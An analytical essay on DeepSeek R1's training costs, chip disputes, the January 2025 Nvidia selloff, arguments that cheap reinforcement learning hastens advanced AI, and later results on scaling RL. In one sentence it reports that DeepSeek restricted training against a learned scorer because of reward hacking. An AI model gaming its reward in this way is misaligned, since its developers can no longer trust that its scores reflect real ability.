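Creative Strategies points out that the heads of American labs benefit from quoting the largest plausible cost because they have to raise money from investors, and that nobody knows what their figures include. In 2023, for example, Sam Altman said OpenAI had spent "much more" than $100 million on "foundational model training", which could mean one run or many. DeepSeek, by contrast, benefits from appearing to have spent little. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* advises readers to remember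 how important the story about computing power is to DeepSeek's reporting.

### The dispute over chips

Observers disagreed about which chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of American export controls. Thompson suspected that Wang had misread a 2024 post by Dylan Patel about "over 50k Hopper GPUs", since the H800 is also a Hopper chip. Amodei admitted to making the same mistake in interviews. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with H20s apparently making up most of the rest.

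Thompson thought the design of V3's training software supported DeepSeek's account. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips, which required programming at a very low level. A company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to make that effort, because those chips have faster connections than the H800.

His argument covers only the chips in the V3 run, though, and DeepSeek could have had H100s elsewhere. In June 2025 US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s bought after the export controls began, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to a later Reuters story carried by CTV News. Whether DeepSeek had those H100s matters a great deal for judging export controls, but it has little bearing on the cost of R1, because owning other chips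 doesn't change how many GPU-hours a training run needs.

### Epoch's estimate for the RL

Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1's training, Epoch tried to work it out from the January paper. Its estimate for R1-Zero multiplied together the number of steps, the questions per step, the rollouts per question, the average length of a rollout, the active parameters, and eight operations per parameter and token (four to generate the token and four to learn from it):

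8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations.

If the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training, at about 23% of capacity, this would take about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1 million. Epoch settled on $1 million for all the training after V3 and thought that estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low. The actual cost was $294,000. The estimate for R1-Zero alone was about five times too high.

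Epoch's estimate was off by a factor of five, which is respectable for a calculation with so many unknowns, because two much larger errors nearly canceled out. One was in the number of rollouts. The paper had not given the number of questions and rollouts, so Epoch took them from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that this was its biggest uncertainty. DeepSeek actually used 32 questions and 16 rollouts per step, so the whole run had about a hundredth of the 524 million rollouts Epoch had assumed.

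Neither Epoch nor DeepSeek has published the next calculation, which puts DeepSeek's numbers into Epoch's formula:

10,400 × 32 × 16 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations.

At full capacity, H800s could have performed about 5.5 × 10²³ floating-point operations in 101,000 GPU-hours. On these assumptions, the chips did useful work at only about 1% of capacity, a twentieth of the rate in pre-training. The run required a hundredth of the computation Epoch had assumed but was about twenty times less efficient, so it used about a fifth of the GPU-hours that Epoch's assumptions implied.

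The 1% figure is rough, because the average of 4,000 tokens comes from the first version of the paper and may not include the longer answers at the end of the run. If the true average was 8,000, the figure is closer to 3%, because each token also takes more computation in a longer text. Both figures are below the 5% that Epoch had considered unrealistically low.

The capacity was probably lost waiting for the longest rollouts to finish. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for 16 steps, so the 198-hour run had 650 rounds of generation and updates, averaging about 18 minutes each. Epoch noted that DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens per second for each request. At that speed, a 4,000-token rollout takes 80 seconds, but one that reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. If even one rollout in 8,192 ran that long, many chips may have been nearly idle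 for most of the round. Moonshot's partial rollouts and the changes that sped up Olmo 3's training were both attempts to reduce this idle time.

R1's reinforcement learning was cheap because DeepSeek did so little of it. At the same efficiency, the 524 million rollouts in Epoch's estimate would have cost about $20 million, more than three times what V3 cost to train.

The disclosure also counts against a suspicion that Patel and colleagues voiced in January. They thought DeepSeek had left the computing power out of its first paper to hide that it had more chips than it admitted. If the later figures are accurate, training R1 took only a quarter as many chips as training V3.

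### Other labs' RL bills

The best comparison is with MiniMax's M1, from June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s and would have cost $534,700 to rent. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each. DeepSeek also used 512 H800s and assumed almost the same price per GPU-hour.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost | What the developer started from |
|---|---|---|---|
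| R1-Zero | 101,000 (H800) | $202,000 | V3 base model |
| R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 (H800) | $294,000 | V3 base model |
| MiniMax-M1 | 258,000 (H800) | $534,700 | an existing model with further pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extra RL | 113,000 (H100) | about $226,000 | a finished reasoning model |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 (A100) | about $4,500 | DeepSeek's smallest distilled model |

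These costs all fall between $200,000 and $550,000, except for DeepScaleR and toy projects like TinyZero's $30 run. DeepSeek's figure was not an outlier for this period, so there is further reason to believe it.

M1 took longer to train than R1 even though its design should have reduced the compute needed for RL. In the usual attention layers, the work per token grows with the length of the text. M1 replaces most of these layers with a faster kind, and at 100,000 tokens it needs about a quarter as many operations as R1. MiniMax also reported that its RL algorithm needed half as many steps as DAPO to reach the same score on a 32-billion-parameter model. But M1 learned to write up to 80,000 tokens, and its training included fixing real software, which requires running the code to determine the reward.

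MiniMax's figure of $534,700 for M1 covers only the RL and leaves out even more than DeepSeek's. Before the RL, the company continued pre-training its existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, mathematics, code, books and other reasoning-heavy material. M1 uses 45.9 billion parameters per token, so this stage took roughly 60% as much computation as V3's entire pre-training. At V3's efficiency it would have cost more than $3 million, about six times as much as the RL. M1's figure is therefore not comparable with V3's $5.6 million, which covers nearly all the stages before RL.

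### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday, January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in Wall Street's history, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure. The Nasdaq fell by 3.1%. Fortune (2025) reported drops of more than 19% at the chip company Broadcom and more than 15% at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips.

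Investors feared that if a small Chinese company could match OpenAI for a few million dollars, American companies would not need the huge numbers of chips they had planned to buy. The $5.6 million figure was already a month old, but DeepSeek's app had since overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and many people were hearing of the company for the first time.

Several observers thought the market had drawn the wrong conclusion. Amodei called the fall "baffling" because AI companies respond to greater efficiency by training better models for the same money. Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, thought the reaction was overblown, partly because he doubted DeepSeek's account of its chips. Nvidia praised R1 as a perfect example of "Test Time Scaling", or spending more computing power on each question. That description served Nvidia's interests, but it was accurate,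 since long chains of thought need far more chip time than immediate replies.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases total use of it. Whether total spending on chips rises depends on how strongly demand responds. If the cost of an answer falls to a tenth, spending doubles if people ask for twenty times as many answers, but halves if they ask for only five times as many. Patel and colleagues thought the argument was overused but closer to the truth than predictions of a chip glut, since the price of renting H100s and H200s had already risen. Sun and Mackenzie report that within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet announced plans for $75 billion of capital spending in 2025.

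Thompson was less sure that the market was wrong. He expected Nvidia to benefit from cheaper AI in the long run. But American labs had so far improved their models mainly by buying better chips, and DeepSeek had shown that careful engineering could replace some of that spending. He thought this cast doubt on the most optimistic forecasts of Nvidia's growth, at least in the near term.

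## The argument from R1 to faster AI progress

Investors saw R1 as a reason to expect less spending on chips. Many people who follow AI closely saw it as a reason to expect faster progress. Their argument has four premises:

1. A simple method, reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards correct final answers, produced large gains.
2. The RL cost little next to pre-training, so companies could multiply their spending on it many times.
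3. Several teams got it to work, so it does not depend on one lab's luck or secret skill.
4. The gains will continue as spending grows, and will reach tasks that matter to science and the economy.

Therefore transformative AI (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is nearer than it seemed.

### Who made the argument

Amodei gave the fullest account of the first two premises. He described a "crossover point" at which nobody had spent much on RL for reasoning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were already working to increase this spending to hundreds of millions of dollars, and then to billions.

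Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. He said DeepSeek's models did not change that forecast, because they lay roughly on the curve of falling costs he had already assumed. He therefore accepted most of the argument but not its last step, that R1 would bring such AI sooner.

Patel and colleagues called reasoning "lower hanging fruit", at a time when pre-training was becoming more expensive and its gains less dependable.

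Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, put more weight on the third premise. He argued that the algorithms that teach a model to reason are only lines of code, and that "discovery can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". He thought reasoning models might surpass the best humans in some areas of mathematics and programming within a year, and he expected an era of "faster progress, less control".

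*Teaching AI to reason*, an essay from early 2025, comes closest to stating the whole argument. It argues that if "basically the simplest version" of RL worked, there was probably a great deal more to try. The RL had cost about $1 million, and a leading company could spend $1 billion on the same process. Data would not run out either, because a model can attempt 100,000 problems and developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. The essay says this could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two years, but that it will probably take longer.

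### How far forecasts moved

Several prominent forecasters began predicting that AGI would arrive sooner around the time of R1's release. According to *Teaching AI to reason*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went from saying that AGI was maybe ten years away to saying it was three to five. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* traces the change to OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, which OpenAI announced a month before R1 came out, so R1 was not the main cause. R1 mostly showed outsiders how such a model could work and how little the training could cost.

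At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thought that a large increase in RL might bring very fast progress that year, especially in programming. He gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, then cut it to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

Some people shortened their forecasts for reasons other than reasoning models. AI 2027 is a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. One of its authors had a median date of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 that July. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* attributes the April change to new forecasting models.

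On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that experts were shortening their timelines again after several strong new coding models came out. Forecasts that change this much within a year are weak support for the argument, so its strength depends on its premises.

Short-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions with results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The median forecast was 88%, partly because some forecasters thought the tasks suited reasoning models. The best score was 81%.

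### A simple method on a strong base

Researchers knew that RL could master Go and StarCraft but, as Matthew Barnett points out in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, they didn't know whether it would work on tasks that need broad knowledge and some creativity. Earlier attempts with Monte Carlo tree search had brought only modest gains. A plain reward for correct answers did much better. This was a real discovery, and the first premise is sound to that extent.

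But the method was simple only because DeepSeek had done the hard work earlier. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* notes that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024. If RL mainly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, the gains from the first round of RL depend on abilities built up over years of pre-training, and a second round on the same base model would produce smaller gains. Greenblatt also mentions that RL on a fixed base may have diminishing returns.

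The usual reply is that base models will also improve. Ball expected companies to apply RL to larger base models and to train later models on the best answers of earlier ones. Grok 3's non-reasoning version did well on AIME 2025, which Barnett took as a sign that xAI had trained it on a reasoning model's outputs. If so, each stage of training can improve the next. This answers the objection, but it also means progress still depends on expensive pre-training, which the low cost of R1's RL had seemed to make less important.

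### Room to spend more, at an unknown rate of return

Suppose a test score rises by b points each time spending on RL goes up tenfold:

score = a + b × log₁₀(spending),

where a is a constant. DeepSeek's bill for turning V3 into R1 was $294,000. Going from there to $1 billion is a factor of about 3,400, or 3.5 tenfold steps. If b is 15 points, those steps add 53 points to the score. If b is 3, they add 11. R1's low cost tells us how many steps remain but nothing about the value of b.

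Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* observes that the published curves for o1, o3 and R1 have roughly this shape. But those curves come from AIME, where R1 had already reached 80% and no model can pass 100%. The value of b might be quite different for designing an experiment or running a business, and nobody had published a curve for those tasks.

The thousandfold figure also depends on which company's budget is considered. R1's training used about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's, so DeepSeek could have increased it only about 19-fold before it matched V3's. Only the richest companies had the resources for a thousandfold increase.

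Even for them, the fast phase would be short. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used ten times as much computing power on o3's reasoning training as on o1's, and released o3 four months later. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute grows about fourfold. If RL starts at a thousandth of the total, it would catch up in about 15 months and could then grow only as fast as the total. Its growth would drop from three tenfold steps a year to 0.6 of one, so the annual gain would fall to a fifth of its earlier size even if b stayed the same.

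Companies may be limited by more than money, because they also need a steady supply of new problems that are hard, varied and checkable. Training a model on its own correct solutions does not supply them, because those solutions answer problems developers already had. Trial runs to find out which problems and rewards work could also cost much more than the final run. Some months after R1, SemiAnalysis found in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that labs were still spending little on RL compared with pre-training, and asked what was holding them back.

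Reasoning models also cost more to run after training. In the example in *How well does RL scale?*, RL improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length, but the model gained much more from writing chains of thought about 30 times as long. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, this longer thinking adds to the cost of every question. 80,000 Hours argues that going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but that the world does not have enough chips to go to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary use.

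Proponents can answer that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per puzzle in late 2024 to reach a high score on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, and a year later it matched that score for $11 per puzzle. But this fall in price does not make the next increase in thinking time any cheaper when a company first tries it.

### Followers and leaders

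The replications are good evidence that the method is robust, but much weaker evidence that the best models will improve faster, because followers can work from the leader's example. R1 reached o1's level a month after OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher than either, so R1's release did not advance the frontier.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. Followers can recreate an existing ability with less computing power, and leaders can reach a new ability with the same amount. R1 is an example of the first. It could have led to the second only if the leaders had learned something new from DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic already knew that RL on chains of thought worked.

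Other labs may have learned more from V3 than from R1. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had found improvements that the leading labs lacked, and expected Western labs to copy them almost immediately. Most of these improvements were to the base model. One, multi-head latent attention, cuts the memory a model needs for the earlier part of a conversation by about 93%. DeepSeek had already introduced it with V2 in May 2024, eight months before R1.

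Replication could still speed up frontier progress indirectly, because more people can now experiment. *Teaching AI to reason* says that "every technique seems to work" and treats this as a sign of how much is left to discover. It could equally mean that the choice of technique matters little, in which case thousands of new experimenters would add little. The earlier results support both readings. Moonshot and DeepSeek got nearly the same scores with different algorithms, but DAPO did much better than plain GRPO, though its model was still far behind the best models of the time.

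### From checkable problems to important ones

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and Barnett accepts only half of it. He expected RL to make AI superhuman at what he calls pure reasoning tasks. For these tasks, the pre-training text already contains much of the relevant knowledge, and a program or another model can easily check the answers. He gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than the top human mathematicians at proving theorems. Specifically, given any mathematical statement, it would find a correct proof or disproof within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could.

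Most paid work is harder to train for with RL than mathematics is. Barnett gives the example of video editing. Instructions for the software are all over the web, but an editor's judgment about each cut is not written down, and a person has to assess whether the result is good. RL needs many such assessments, and each one is slow and expensive. Barnett therefore expected AI to excel at mathematics well before it could reliably operate a computer in place of an office worker.

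Some proponents reply that AI doesn't need to be good at everything, because the tasks that suit RL are the ones that matter for AI research. According to *Teaching AI to reason*, that research happens entirely on computers, has measurable results, and needs more software engineering than is available. An AI that did this work well could help build its successor, which could then learn the remaining tasks. The essay puts the chance that this would start a self-reinforcing loop of algorithmic improvement at roughly 50%.

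Barnett doubted that reasoning models would fully automate AI research within a few years, because much of it depends on experiments whose outcomes are hard to check. 80,000 Hours adds that AI companies do a lot besides writing software, so if programming became free, another step would soon become the bottleneck. It also argues that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a company might need all the help AI provides just to keep its present pace.

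Another possibility was that skills learned on checkable problems would carry over to other tasks. This was a reasonable hope in early 2025, because training chat models to follow instructions had carried over to almost every kind of request. By late 2025, 80,000 Hours found that this had mostly not happened with reasoning. Making models much better at mathematics and programming did not make them good at booking a flight or organizing an event. Agents got better at such work because companies trained them on it.

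Companies were building special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this effort is pointless if AI will soon learn on the job as people do, and that otherwise human-like AI is not close.

Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei a similar question in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said the environments are not meant to teach every skill separately. He compared them with early pre-training. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow set of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks it had never seen. He expected RL to follow the same course as it spreads from contest mathematics to programming and then to many other tasks. He also said that Anthropic saw performance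 rise with the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of RL tasks, much as it had in pre-training.

The analogy is plausible, and Amodei has seen data that outsiders have not. But OpenAI could collect a broad sample of the web that already existed, whereas somebody has to build each RL environment and its checker. Amodei himself was 90% confident of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery, or writing a novel.

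### Progress that forecasts already assumed

Even if all four premises are true, they show that AI is nearer than it seemed only if R1 was a bigger advance than forecasters already expected.

Greenblatt explains in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* why this is a demanding test. A steady trend in AI consists of many separate advances. Each looks to insiders like the one that will break the trend, but progress would slow without them. A forecaster who extends the trend has therefore already assumed that something like reasoning models will come along. Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at large scale and scaled-up generative pre-training. He thinks RL sped up progress somewhat in 2025, but did not cause a break of that size.

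One reply is that a temporary speedup still has lasting effects. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a person would need. This length used to double about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that it has doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, and expects the old pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would multiply the length by about 116, compared with 11 at the slower pace. Models could then complete tasks about ten times as long as the old trend predicted, which would put them about two years ahead of it.

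That two-year lead is the best case for the conclusion, at least in programming, but it lasts only if progress then resumes at its old rate. If companies got the speedup by making easy improvements earlier than they otherwise would have, progress could later fall below the old trend and cancel part of the lead.

### What followed for chip exports

If the second premise is right and companies can multiply their RL spending many times and keep gaining, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips. Amodei used this reasoning to argue that DeepSeek's success made American limits on chip sales to China more important. Lin and Heim add that a company with more chips can also run more experiments, most of which fail. Some commentators drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that R1 had made the limits pointless because DeepSeek had done so well with so little.

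Ball thought the controls could never have stopped a Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score. They could limit how many people it served, since reasoning models use far more computing power per answer. In a reply to Amodei, translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese engineer argues that controls may change the pace of competition but cannot stop the technology from spreading. Much of this dispute depends on the value of b. A tenfold advantage in chips produces a clearly better model if b is high, but followers can stay close for little money if it is low.

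### Predictions that events can test

| Prediction | Source | Due | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The period when several companies can make good reasoning models will soon end | Amodei | no date, but "rapidly" | several companies stay level with the leader |
| Matching a rival's model will take longer | Patel and colleagues | no date | gaps as short as R1's, or shorter |
| Growth in RL compute will slow to about fourfold a year | Epoch AI | around 2026 | tenfold increases every few months continue |
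| AI agents will surpass people at coding tasks that take several hours | *Teaching AI to reason* | early 2027 | people still do better |
| AI will prove theorems better than top mathematicians (3 in 5 chance) | Epoch AI | end of 2027 | any leading mathematician has a higher success rate |
| AI will be smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Amodei | 2026 to 2027 | large areas of work where people remain better |

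The first two predictions follow from the second and fourth premises. When $1 million was enough to improve a model substantially, many companies could afford to spend it. Once the same stage costs $1 billion and spending more still produces better models, only a few can keep up. If followers stay close anyway, either the extra spending is improving models less than its supporters hoped, or knowledge is spreading fast enough to make up for the followers' smaller budgets.

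Taken literally, Amodei's prediction was wrong, if a "good" reasoning model means one roughly as good as o1 in mathematics. More organizations could make such a model at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, including Mistral and the nonprofit Allen Institute. He presumably meant frontier models, but more than one company was still making those in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released major new coding models on the same day.

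Patel and colleagues' prediction is harder to check because the starting gap depends on which o1 release one counts from. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, but only weeks after the December version that DeepSeek compared it with. If a rival matched a later model in 80 days, the gap would have shrunk if measured from the announcement but grown if measured from the December version.

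## What happened when labs scaled up reinforcement learning

People who expected faster progress assumed that models would keep improving as companies spent far more on reinforcement learning (RL) than DeepSeek had. OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all raised their spending since, though most have said little about how much. Their models improved, but this also depended on stronger base models, longer chains of thought and new tasks.

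### The first tenfold steps

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not say what kind of compute this was. Epoch AI thinks it was reasoning training alone, because an early version of o1 with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored around 25%. A model with that little total training compute would be very unlikely to score so high.

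The AIME score started at 25%, so four tenfold steps could add at most 75 points, and the average gain was less than 19 points per step. That is a high return. After the fourth step, the score had little room left to rise, so the chart could not show how much a fifth step would help on harder problems.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites xAI's launch post for a similar jump in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4. This multiple is hard to interpret without the starting amount. Ten times an RL budget like R1's would still be less than the compute used to pre-train V3, but ten times a much larger budget might exceed it.

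### DeepSeek's models after R1

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, as R1-0528, and released V3.2 that December. R1's training had taken about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the budget for training after pre-training was more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If that percentage refers to V3's original pre-training, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000 at $2 an hour. That minimum is only 1.8 times the cost of training R1, though the actual amount could be much higher.

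DeepSeek reports that scores rose consistently as it extended RL training, and it expected further gains from more compute. V3.2 scored 93.1% on AIME 2025, where R1 had averaged about 75%, and its Codeforces rating was 2386, compared with 2029 for R1. These gains can't be attributed to RL alone, because DeepSeek had also continued pre-training the base model.

DeepSeek limited the length of V3.2's chains of thought to keep the model affordable. It also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning problems and with a weaker length penalty. The table gives each model's score and, in brackets, its average output in tokens. IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad-level mathematics problems with short answers.

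| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) | 95.0% (15,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) | 83.3% (18,000) |
| Codeforces rating | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) | 2708 (22,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 91.9% (8,000) |

Speciale nearly matched Gemini, Google's best model of late 2025, on Codeforces, but generated three and a half times as much text. On GPQA Diamond, it generated twice as much text as Gemini and still scored six points lower. Longer reasoning made up for some of DeepSeek's disadvantage in mathematics and programming but helped less with scientific knowledge.

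DeepSeek's training of V3.2 also tested the worry that companies would run out of suitable tasks. DeepSeek trained the model on about 85,000 tasks for agents, mostly web searches and software repairs. An AI agent created 4,417 of these tasks entirely, collecting data, writing the tools, and then writing a problem along with a program to check the answer. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must together cost less than 350 yuan. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can check it instantly. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts.

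People do not have to build every training environment by hand, at least when the task has a checkable answer. DeepSeek says that V3.2 improved on tool-use tests whose environments were not in its training, which supports Amodei's hope that broad RL will generalize. But V3.2 still trailed GPT-5 on one of these tests, MCP-Mark, scoring 38.0% to GPT-5's 50.9%.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change, in which on-policy distillation replaced the final RL stage of V3.2's training. In that stage, one model had learned all the domains together. For V4, DeepSeek still used GRPO, training a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, programming or following instructions. It then combined more than ten specialists into one model by having the relevant specialist teach the model on each of the model's own attempts.

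DeepSeek also became less wary of learned rewards. For R1, it had limited training against a learned scorer to the last 400 steps because of reward hacking. For V4, the model grades answers to tasks that a program can't check, using a written list of criteria, and RL trains it to answer and grade well at the same time. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with very little human labeling.

Pre-training also kept growing. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about three times as much computation as V3's. DeepSeek evidently thought it still needed a better base model, even with RL.

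### An S-shaped curve

Companies' reports rarely separate the effect of more RL from everything else that changed. Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, did so in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested it regularly on 1,000 problems they had set aside. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

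score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute spent so far and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, about as many as R1-Zero took on older chips. It had a ceiling of 64.5%, a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. At 10,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 / 10,000)^1.70 is 1.16, so the model had made 1/2.16, or 46%, of its total gain. At 100,000 GPU-hours, it had made 98%. Another tenfold increase in compute could therefore add only about 2% of the total gain.

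The next table compares this run, which used a batch size of 2,048, with the curve for a batch size of 768. The paper does not give the starting score, R₀, so the table uses an assumed value of 25% for both.

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 58.6% | 43.3% |
| 20,000 | 60.3% | 54.1% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.6% |
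| 1,000,000 | 61.0% | 64.5% |

The smaller batch scores far higher at 5,000 GPU-hours but lower at 50,000, so a lab that relied on short trial runs would have picked the wrong batch size. It could avoid this mistake by fitting a curve to the scores. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run accurately predicted its score at 100,000.

Khatri and colleagues then sorted the design choices by their effect. Some raise the ceiling:

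- A larger model. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, had a ceiling of 71%, compared with 61% for the 8-billion-parameter model. It passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the RL compute.
- More room to think. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 lifted the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but it took more than four times as much compute to get halfway there.
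- Agreement between the program that writes the rollouts and the one that trains on them. Calculating the last layer more precisely in both raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe.
- The form of the update. The upper clipping limit that DAPO loosened changed the ceiling itself, while a newer update rule from MiniMax was much less sensitive to its settings.

Other choices mostly changed the speed. Neither dividing advantages by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO had dropped, nor replacing a forced stop with a penalty for long answers made much difference to the result. Most single changes to the final recipe left the ceiling within the two-point margin of error.

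This helps explain why Moonshot could match DeepSeek with a different formula, while DAPO did so much better than plain GRPO.

On the S-curve, the gain from each tenfold increase in spending also varies. With the assumed starting score, going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 20 points, and the next tenfold increase adds less than one. An early measurement of the return would therefore badly mislead anyone planning a billion-dollar run.

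But the ceiling applies only to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues scaled up by training repeatedly on the same 53,000 problems, and they drew their test problems from the same collection. A company that adds harder problems or uses a stronger base model starts on a new curve. The experiments show that adding compute alone eventually stops helping, but they don't show that RL as a whole had reached a limit.

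### Two arguments for a slowdown

Epoch AI had expected tenfold increases in RL every few months until its cost approached that of pre-training, perhaps by 2026. DeepSeek seems to have scaled up its RL much more slowly. Epoch had estimated that R1's RL cost about 20% as much as V3's pre-training. The share turned out to be much smaller, which left even more room to grow, yet almost a year later DeepSeek said only that the share had passed 10%. The limit Epoch described is real, but DeepSeek had other reasons to go slowly. It needed working training environments, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists too little computing power after pre-training as a general weakness of open models.

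The share of compute spent on RL is also a poor guide to how good a model is. Epoch estimated that Nvidia used less than 1% of the base model's pre-training compute for the RL of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1. Microsoft used less than 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. Both companies had first trained their models on chains of thought from other reasoning models, which means other labs had already done much of the RL behind these results.

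In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic. Using benchmark results for OpenAI's models, he calculates that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute typically brings the same gain as letting a model think 100 times as long. At that rate, ten times as much RL compute is worth only about three times as much thinking. Companies could afford the first tenfold increases because they started with very little RL compute. Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon, and most later gains to come from longer, more expensive chains of thought.

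RL is likely to learn slowly because a right-or-wrong score contains at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 100 tokens or 100,000. If the model already succeeds 95% of the time, the average falls below a third of a bit. On-policy distillation provides a correction at every token, which may be part of why DeepSeek used it for V4. But it needs a teacher that already has the skill, so DeepSeek still had to train the specialist teachers with RL.

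V3.2-Speciale fits Ord's account well, since its higher scores came with much longer answers. But companies can also reduce the computation that long answers require. When the text is a million tokens long, V4's larger model needs only 27% as much computation for each new token as V3.2 did. This doesn't make RL more efficient, but it weakens the conclusion that running costs must rise as fast as answer length.

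The strongest evidence from 2026 against a general stall is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October. In the launch post on Kimi's website, Moonshot says it started from its earlier Kimi K3 and used substantially more compute for post-training. The company says it ran RL across hundreds of domains at once and found that each increase brought "stable, predictable returns". Kimi's score on the Intelligence Index, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, rose from 44 to 55, according to Schock (2026) in *Aufholjagd*.

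Eleven points is a large gain to get without pre-training a new base model. But Moonshot published no compute figures with the claim, so outsiders cannot calculate how much each increase in compute added. The gain was 11 points per tenfold increase if Moonshot used ten times as much compute as on K3, but only 5.5 points if it used a hundred times as much. Moonshot also added new domains and improved its training software, so the result is compatible with both S-curves for individual tasks and steady progress overall.

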